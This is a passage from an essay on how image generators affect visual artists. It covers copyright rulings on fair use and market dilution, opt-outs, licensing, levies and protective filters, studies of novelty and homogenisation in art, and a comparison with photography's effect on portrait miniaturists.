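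A third argument, market dilution, is that a generator can damage the market for an artist's work by flooding it with competing pictures, even if none is a copy. Alsup rejected this in the Anthropic case, on the ground that copyright does not protect authors from this kind of competition any more than it protects them from competition by schoolchildren who were taught to write well. Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria disagreed in a suit against Meta. He thought dilution could often defeat a fair use defence, but ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had brought too little evidence of it.

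Artists now have better evidence than those authors did. In the stock library that Goldberg and Lam studied, sales of human-made images fell by around 30% relative to the comparison group after the library began accepting generated ones. A court might still ask whether the copying caused the loss, since a generator trained on other people's pictures might have taken the same sales. Dilution is also hard to reconcile with the rule that anyone may imitate a style. If a thousand illustrators may lawfully paint foggy harbours, it seems odd to hold a company liable because its generator produces them. The best answer is probably that the illustrators did not need to copy Lind's paintings first, but that returns the argument to consent.

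Other courts are still working out which questions they need to answer. In October 2026, the judge in music publishers' suit against Anthropic over song lyrics called the company's fair use arguments "slippery", according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer': Fair Use Fight Irks Anthropic Judge*. The judge also complained of not getting clear answers about which kinds of AI output were at issue.

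### Opt-outs and licences

An opt-out lets training go ahead unless the artist objects. European Union law works roughly like this. It allows companies to copy works for data mining if they have lawful access to them and the owner has not reserved the right. This favors model makers, because most people never change a default. Artists have to object for every picture, other people may have posted copies without the objection, and an opt-out does not change a model already trained on the work. Artists also can't easily check whether a company obeyed.

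The DeviantArt case suggests that offering an opt-out after artists object may not win them back. DeviantArt changed its default within two days, but posts still fell. Lin also cites a study of the Chinese art site LOFTER, where artists published 40% to 50% less after the site introduced a generator, and their output did not recover when the site removed it.

Under a licence, the company asks first and usually pays. Lin favours a market in which artists decide whether to sell their work for training. This would address the complaint about consent better than anything else, and large libraries can already take part. An individual artist may receive as little as Lind's $20 unless artists bargain together. Peukert and colleagues suggest paying active contributors more, because they withdraw most when companies use their work without paying.

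Licensing also does little to protect artists from competition. The illustrator who lost the croissant menu gets nothing from a generator trained on licensed work. In the model of a platform that sells its own generated images, paying creators can even leave them with fewer sales.

### Levies and protective filters

A levy is a charge on a whole industry that a collecting body shares out among creators. Germany has long charged makers of recording equipment a levy because people use it to copy music at home. A levy on image generators could pay artists without anyone having to prove which pictures a model had used, so it could also reach lesser-known artists, such as an illustrator who draws menus. But it would not let artists refuse to have their work used. Somebody would also have to decide who counts as an artist and how much each one has lost, and established members of collecting societies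 would probably do better than beginners. Companies that make generators might pass the cost on to users, including small businesses such as a bakery that needs a sign.

Artists who don't want to wait for governments to act can use filters such as Glaze, which researchers at the University of Chicago developed. A filter changes a picture slightly before the artist posts it. People barely notice the changes, but a generator that trains on the picture learns its style or content incorrectly.

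Filters are most useful against someone who wants to imitate one artist, because the filtered pictures may then make up most of the training data. In a collection of billions, one artist's filtered pictures will usually make little difference. Filters can't protect unfiltered copies that are already online, and developers can look for ways to clean the pictures or train models that the changes don't affect. A filter that works when an artist posts a picture might therefore stop working later, when it is too late to take the picture back.

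## What artists contribute to a culture, and what is lost if fewer of them work

Licence fees or a levy might replace an artist's lost income, but other people also lose something when an artist stops working. How much they lose depends on what artists contribute to a culture besides pictures.

### The painter's other jobs

Marta Lind, the invented painter of the foggy harbour, makes her living by selling paintings, but she also contributes to her town in other ways. Younger painters along the coast have taken up her way of painting fog. She painted the fish market the year before it closed, and her picture shapes how people remember it. She letters the local boats in a script she learned from a retired sign painter and has taught to two assistants. When a fisherman complained that she had made his crew look drunk, she had to defend the picture or change it.

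Artists like Lind start styles, record and interpret their own time, carry on traditions, train successors and take responsibility for what they make. Jones, Gupta and Ritchie, two historians and an artist at MIT, worry most about new styles. In *Visual Artists, Technological Shock, and Generative AI* (2024), they argue that image generators endanger a role that belongs to visual artists alone, constantly inventing forms nobody has seen before.

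Most commissions involve little of this. Nobody founds a school of painting with a croissant on a café menu, and a culture barely notices when a generator draws the croissant instead. To show that the lost croissant matters, critics need a longer argument:

1. New styles come mostly from people who have practised for years.
2. People can practise for that long only if they get income or attention for it.
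3. Image generators reduce both.
4. Generated images do not replace what those people would have contributed.

### Years of practice

History supports the premise that art depends on practice, though not necessarily on professional training. Henri Rousseau, a toll collector in Paris, taught himself to paint and painted for decades. The New York teenagers who developed an art of spray-can lettering in the 1970s filled notebooks with sketches before they painted trains.

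The same examples weaken the premise about income. Rousseau had a job and later a pension, and the teenagers earned nothing from the trains, though they did get attention. But income gives artists time to draw. An illustrator who draws 30 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, reaches 15,000 hours in ten years, while someone who draws six hours a week after work needs fifty years. Money also pays for work that hardly anyone can do in the evenings, such as an animated feature film or a history book whose illustrator spends weeks in archives. If artists' incomes fall, a culture would probably lose pictures that take a lot of time and money to make before it loses quick ones.

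The best evidence is for the claim that generators reduce artists' income and the attention they receive, as with the lost bookmarks on Pixiv and the lost sales at the stock library. It is much less clear that this puts beginners off. *Glaze* (2023), the paper that introduced the protective filter, includes a survey of 1,207 people, nearly all professional artists. Of these, 88% expected AI imitation to discourage new students and 70% expected it to diminish creativity. These are forecasts by worried professionals, and the survey did not count students. D&AD (2026), a British organisation known for its design and advertising awards, asked 197 creative leaders about AI and concluded that the entry-level jobs where people learn judgement are disappearing. Creative leaders see who gets hired, but the report was sponsored by Shutterstock Studios, which has its own interest in the subject.

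Some artists have gained. In a survey by Jiang and colleagues, an illustrator and printer said the spread of generated art had brought in more customers, because people cared about handmade things more than one might think. Handmade pictures could become more prized as generated ones become ordinary, as handmade furniture did after factories began making most furniture. But few people make a living from handmade furniture, and 61% of the artists surveyed felt negative about the future of their careers, while 17% felt positive.

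### Accused of using a generator

Generators can reduce the attention artists get, even from viewers who prefer human work, because those viewers start to doubt that a person made what they are seeing. One illustrator told Jiang and colleagues that people online now look at art more to work out whether a generator made it than to enjoy it. Another artist, who had seen colleagues falsely accused of using generators, records the making of most pieces as proof.

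In August 2023 the well-known Japanese illustrator Araizumi had to publicly rebut accusations of using AI-generated art. Automaton's *Famous Japanese illustrator accused of using AI generated art* (2023) reports that Araizumi posted screenshots and a video of the layers in the image files, from rough sketch to finished colours. Most of the accusers then fell silent, and only a handful apologised.

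Publishing proof that a drawing was made by hand does not always stop people from calling it AI-generated. In *When online commenters 'detect' my art as AI*, the comic artist David Revoy (2026) collects dozens of such comments about hand-drawn work, although Revoy publishes time-lapse recordings of the drawing. Revoy has put art online for more than 20 years and says that companies trained generators on it without consent. If so, some generated pictures may look like Revoy's because the generators were trained on Revoy's art, and commenters then treat the resemblance as evidence against Revoy.

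Detection software can make matters worse. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes an artist with decades of experience whose work a "detection site" labeled machine-made. People then spread the result as fact.

Even fairly good judges will make many false accusations if most pictures are human-made. Suppose a site has 100 pictures, ten of them generated, and viewers judge each kind correctly 70% of the time. They will catch seven of the generated pictures but also accuse 27 of the 90 human-made ones, so about four in five accusations will be wrong. *Judging AI-generated paintings* cites an experiment in which people told unlabelled generated paintings from human ones more often than chance, but fair accusations require much greater accuracy than that.

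In a May 2026 prank, an X user posted a real Monet painting of water lilies, said it was an AI image in Monet's style, and asked people to explain what made it inferior to a real one. Creative Bloq's *How an 'AI' Monet painting fooled 7M people* (2026) has an exaggerated headline, because seven million is the number of views. The viewers were also misled about a real painting, rather than failing to recognise a generated one. But an AI label that can make people look for faults in a Monet can do the same to the work of an unknown painter, who has no museum to vouch for it.

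### Unusual subjects, familiar looks

Doubts about human work would matter less to a culture if generated pictures were just as inventive. The best evidence on whether they are comes from economists and computer scientists who have measured novelty on art-sharing sites.

Zhou and Lee (2024), in *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art*, analysed more than 4 million works by over 50,000 users of one large site, including about 5,800 known to have adopted image generators. Compared with other users, adopters posted about seven extra pictures in the month they started and 15 extra in the next, then settled at a level above their old one. By the sixth month, the share of views of their work that led to a favourite had risen from 2% to 3%.

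Zhou and Lee used software to score how much each picture's subject and look differed from those of other pictures. Pictures by artists who adopted image generators became less novel on average in both respects. These artists' most unusual looks became less unusual, while their most unusual subjects became slightly more so, although the statistical evidence for the change in subjects is marginal.

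The fall in average novelty is not very alarming by itself, because a user who once posted one dragon a month and now posts ten similar dragons lowers the average without having fewer ideas. The fall in novelty among the most unusual-looking images is harder to explain this way, since making more attempts should, if anything, make a user's most unusual image more unusual. Zhou and Lee suggest that people who adopt image generators settle on a preferred style, helped by formulaic prompts and widely shared add-ons.

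A later study by two of the same team and a colleague, *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI* (Zhou, Lee and Gu, 2025), is more encouraging. It followed 31,076 digital artists from August 2021 to December 2023 and compared those who adopted generative AI with similar artists who did not. Zhou, Lee and Gu described the subject of each picture in words and placed the descriptions in a space where similar subjects lie close together. The space is like a map with a pin for each picture and a rubber band stretched around all the pins. The pins touching the band are the pictures with the most unusual subjects, and the band moves outwards when somebody posts a picture with an even more unusual one.

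After Stable Diffusion 1.5 came out in October 2022, the range of subjects in adopters' pictures grew faster than in non-adopters'. Over the whole period after Midjourney's launch, adopters had about 2.2% more pictures at the edge of the range. When Zhou and colleagues recalculated as if adopters had posted no more than non-adopters, adopters had about 2.1% fewer. Generators therefore helped people find unusual subjects by letting them make more attempts, though each attempt became less likely to succeed. People who had explored widely before adopting a generator posted little more afterwards and gained little.

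Among people who adopted image generators, the unusual subjects also came from more of them. Before generators, the top tenth of eventual adopters made nearly 35% of the group's pictures with unusual subjects, and by the end of 2023 they made about 23%. Among non-adopters, the top tenth made more than 30% throughout. This is the best evidence against the premise that novelty depends on a practised few, at least for subjects.

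The map reveals little about styles because it records only what a picture shows. The Impressionists painted rivers, picnics and railway stations, so their pictures would sit among thousands of others and would not have extended the map's edge. A picture of bees driving a submarine would extend it, even if the picture had no lasting value. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they measured novelty, not value, and that a fusion of Western and African art like Picasso's might not lie on the edge. Most of the artists they studied were hobbyists. A culture that depends on generators may therefore get stranger subjects while its pictures look more alike.

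### Where the pictures drift without people

Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, studied image generation with no people in the process. Stable Diffusion XL drew a picture from a prompt, and a second model, LLaVA, described the picture in at most 50 words. The description became the next prompt, and each run repeated this loop 100 times. They did 700 runs, using 100 starting prompts chosen to be as different as possible, each at seven settings for how freely LLaVA varied its wording.

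One run began with a picture of a prime minister studying strategy documents, moved on to a library and ended with a luxurious red room. The final pictures fell into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, cities at night and palatial interiors. Hintze and colleagues call the result "visual elevator music". Changing LLaVA's setting made the changes from one picture to the next larger or smaller, but the runs still ended with much the same kinds of pictures.

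The result is broader than the number 12 suggests, because that number came from a statistical rule for sorting descriptions, and some of the groups are as broad as food and home life. The drift seems robust, since it appeared with all 16 combinations of four generators and four describing models. The choice of describing model accounted for about 14% of the variation in how much the content changed from step to step, and the choice of generator for almost none. Much of the drift probably comes from reducing a picture to a short text. In the 1930s the psychologist Frederic Bartlett showed that people who retell stories or redraw pictures in a chain also drift towards what they already expect.

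Few people make pictures this way, since a user who asked for a prime minister and got a lighthouse would try again. The experiment is closer to automated work, such as a content farm that uses a chatbot to write prompts, although a content farm usually stops after one picture.

If generated pictures fill the web and developers train new models on them, the models may gradually lose the ability to draw rare kinds of picture. Hintze and colleagues cite earlier research that found this effect, called model collapse, when models trained repeatedly on generated material. Developers can avoid it by choosing their training data carefully, but they would then need a steady supply of new human pictures, so a fall in the number of working artists could eventually make the generators worse too.

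Involving people seems to help keep AI output diverse. *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026) compared groups of people, groups of AI agents and mixed groups on a creative search task. The mixed groups did best, and their guesses remained highly diverse. Guesses in an experiment are very different from paintings, but the result suggests that generic output comes partly from how people use the models.

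### Ten villages and six patterns

Variety can rise in every place while falling overall. For example, ten villages might each paint their doors in two patterns of their own. If a design app then offers all ten the same six patterns and the villagers abandon the old ones, each village goes from two patterns to six. Someone who studies a single village will find that variety has tripled, even though the region has gone from 20 patterns to six.

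The stock library that Goldberg and Lam studied is like one of these villages. Its new images became slightly more varied within each keyword, but other libraries were receiving pictures from the same few generators. Nobody has yet measured whether the libraries grew more alike, which would require comparing pictures across many sites and countries over several years.

For *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Doshi and Hauser gave some participants ideas from a language model for a short story. Readers found these stories more creative, better written and more enjoyable, especially when the writers were less creative to begin with. But the stories were more alike than those that people wrote alone. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by taking the help but together they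 produce a narrower range of stories.

British creative workers seem to be in a similar position. DIGIT Lab's *Four in five designers (81%) say AI dulls creativity* reports a survey of 500 of them for a research centre at the University of Exeter. In the survey, 78% thought AI was making creative work feel soulless, and only 11% thought its output should count as true creativity. Yet 94% used it somewhere in their process, and 42% relied on it daily. Most of the artists Jiang and colleagues surveyed, by contrast, avoided it. The British survey included writers and journalists and counted any use, and its press release does not describe how the centre found its respondents. Still, a designer with a deadline may well use a tool that makes everyone's work a little duller, because refusing would not help the designer and would do little for everyone else.

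Jones and colleagues give an example of this dullness. Publicity material for a 2024 conversation between MIT's president and Sam Altman showed a robot and a beaver chatting by a fire. The prompt had asked DALL-E for "Impressionism", but the picture had none of the thick paint, visible brushwork or experiments with colour that made the Impressionists' work new. Generators have improved since, and a current one might well produce convincing brushwork, but it would be imitating a style from the 1870s.

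### Recording, teaching and answering for the work

Novelty scores cannot measure whether a picture records something its maker saw. In courts that ban cameras, the public often sees a trial only through a sketch artist's drawings. An image generator could produce a plausible defendant, but nobody would learn from the picture how the real one looked when the judge read the verdict. If there were fewer artists, many people would still record the world, since almost everyone carries a camera. Phone pictures would preserve Lind's fish market in far more detail than her painting did, but they would not convey a view of what the town was losing, as hers did, unless one of the photographers set out to express one.

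A museum can store a boat with its lettering, and a video can show how the sign painter held the brush, but the skill survives only if somebody practises it. A tradition can be lost if a single generation doesn't learn it. Lind's assistants learned the script because she could pay them to help, so they would lose their lessons if she lost her commissions. Generators and chatbots might help a learner by explaining a technique or suggesting exercises. But Jones and colleagues fear that students may use the tools to avoid learning to see and draw for themselves. They base this on their experience as teachers and offer no measurements.

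An editor who prints a cruel caricature is responsible for it whether a person or a program drew it. But if a program drew it, the editor can often explain only why it seemed good enough to print. When the fisherman complained to Lind that his crew looked drunk, she could tell him why she had painted their faces that way. If a generator had made the picture, the faces might have been a default that the person hearing his complaint had never thought about.

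### People who make art with generators

Some people could never have made art without an image generator. Jessica Fjeld of Harvard, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *artificial intelligence and creativity* (2019), said that AI art adds to cultural diversity by involving people who had never made art before. Aesthetics for Birds, a blog on the philosophy of art, notes the related argument that AI will help artists with accessibility needs. Someone whose hands shake too much to hold a pen can now make the comic they have had in mind for years, which is valuable even if the comic starts no new style.

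Other people treat the generator as an artistic medium. *The Prompt Artists* (2023) studied prolific users of early generators and found that they considered the prompt and the picture together to be the work. They also wrote prompt templates for others to fill in. This looks like the start of a tradition, with shared forms and people who pass them on. *Art and the science of generative AI* (2023) also argues that generators are a new medium with its own possibilities and do not mean the end of art.

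Artists who work seriously with generators seldom accept the first result. According to Jones and colleagues, some paint or embroider on the pictures, and the most ambitious build their own training sets or write new code. Many also value the glitches and dislike it when developers remove them. Zhou and Lee's findings fit this, since adopters who explored more novel subjects tended to earn more favourites. These artists also practise for years, so the premise about practice does not apply only to work made by hand.

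It is unclear whether people who start making images with generators will make up for the artists who leave. Both groups need an audience, and both compete with the same huge number of pictures. Many prompting tricks learned in 2022 are no longer useful, while drawing skills learned that year still are. People who start with a generator may go on to learn other skills, but nobody has followed enough of them for long enough to know how many do.

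### The portrait miniaturists

Defenders of image generators often compare them with photography, which art survived even though the poet Charles Baudelaire called it art's mortal enemy. Jones and colleagues contrast Baudelaire with Frederick Douglass, the American abolitionist, who often sat for photographers, partly to counter racist caricatures. Douglass pointed out that a servant girl earning a few shillings a week could now own a better likeness of herself than noble ladies and royalty once could.

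Before photography, a family that wanted a small portrait to carry or send abroad could buy a watercolour on ivory a few centimetres high. Louis Daguerre's photographic process became public in 1839, and within a generation photographers had taken over most of the miniaturists' trade. Some miniaturists became photographers. Henry Collen, who had painted miniatures for Queen Victoria, was making photographic portraits in London in the early 1840s. Others coloured photographs by hand, much as illustrators now correct generated pictures. Miniature painting had a modest revival towards the end of the century, but miniatures never again became the usual kind of small portrait.

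The comparison with photography holds in several ways. Photography was a cheap new process that destroyed a skilled trade, gave poorer people something only the rich had been able to afford, and eventually led to new art. In 1919, for example, the Dada artist Hannah Höch was cutting up printed photographs to make collages that mocked German society. Some art historians also argue that photography pushed painters towards abstraction because they no longer had to depict things accurately. Baudelaire's prediction that photography would corrupt art turned out to be badly wrong, which is a reason to be cautious about predictions that generators will kill art.

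Photography took work from painters of miniature portraits, but it also created thousands of similar jobs because every sitter needed a camera operator. A miniaturist who knew how to pose a nervous client could take one of those jobs. An image generator, by contrast, can serve millions of customers, most of whom operate it themselves. It also learns from pictures made by the artists it competes with, whereas Daguerre did not need miniatures to make his camera work.

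Painters could also turn to abstraction, which photography could not produce for decades. Today an artist who invents a style and posts it online may find that within weeks somebody has trained an add-on for an image generator to imitate it. Artists may instead find refuge in work that isn't a flat picture. Jones and colleagues observed in 2024 that most generated art was still two-dimensional and on screens, unlike performance, installations and art made for a particular place.

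Photography also spread slowly enough for people to argue about it, adapt to it and teach it, while image generators went from curiosities to everyday tools in about three years. Even so, the people who gained from photography were mostly not those it had put out of work. For example, the first abstract paintings appeared around 1910, by which time a miniaturist who had lost the trade in 1850 would almost certainly have died.
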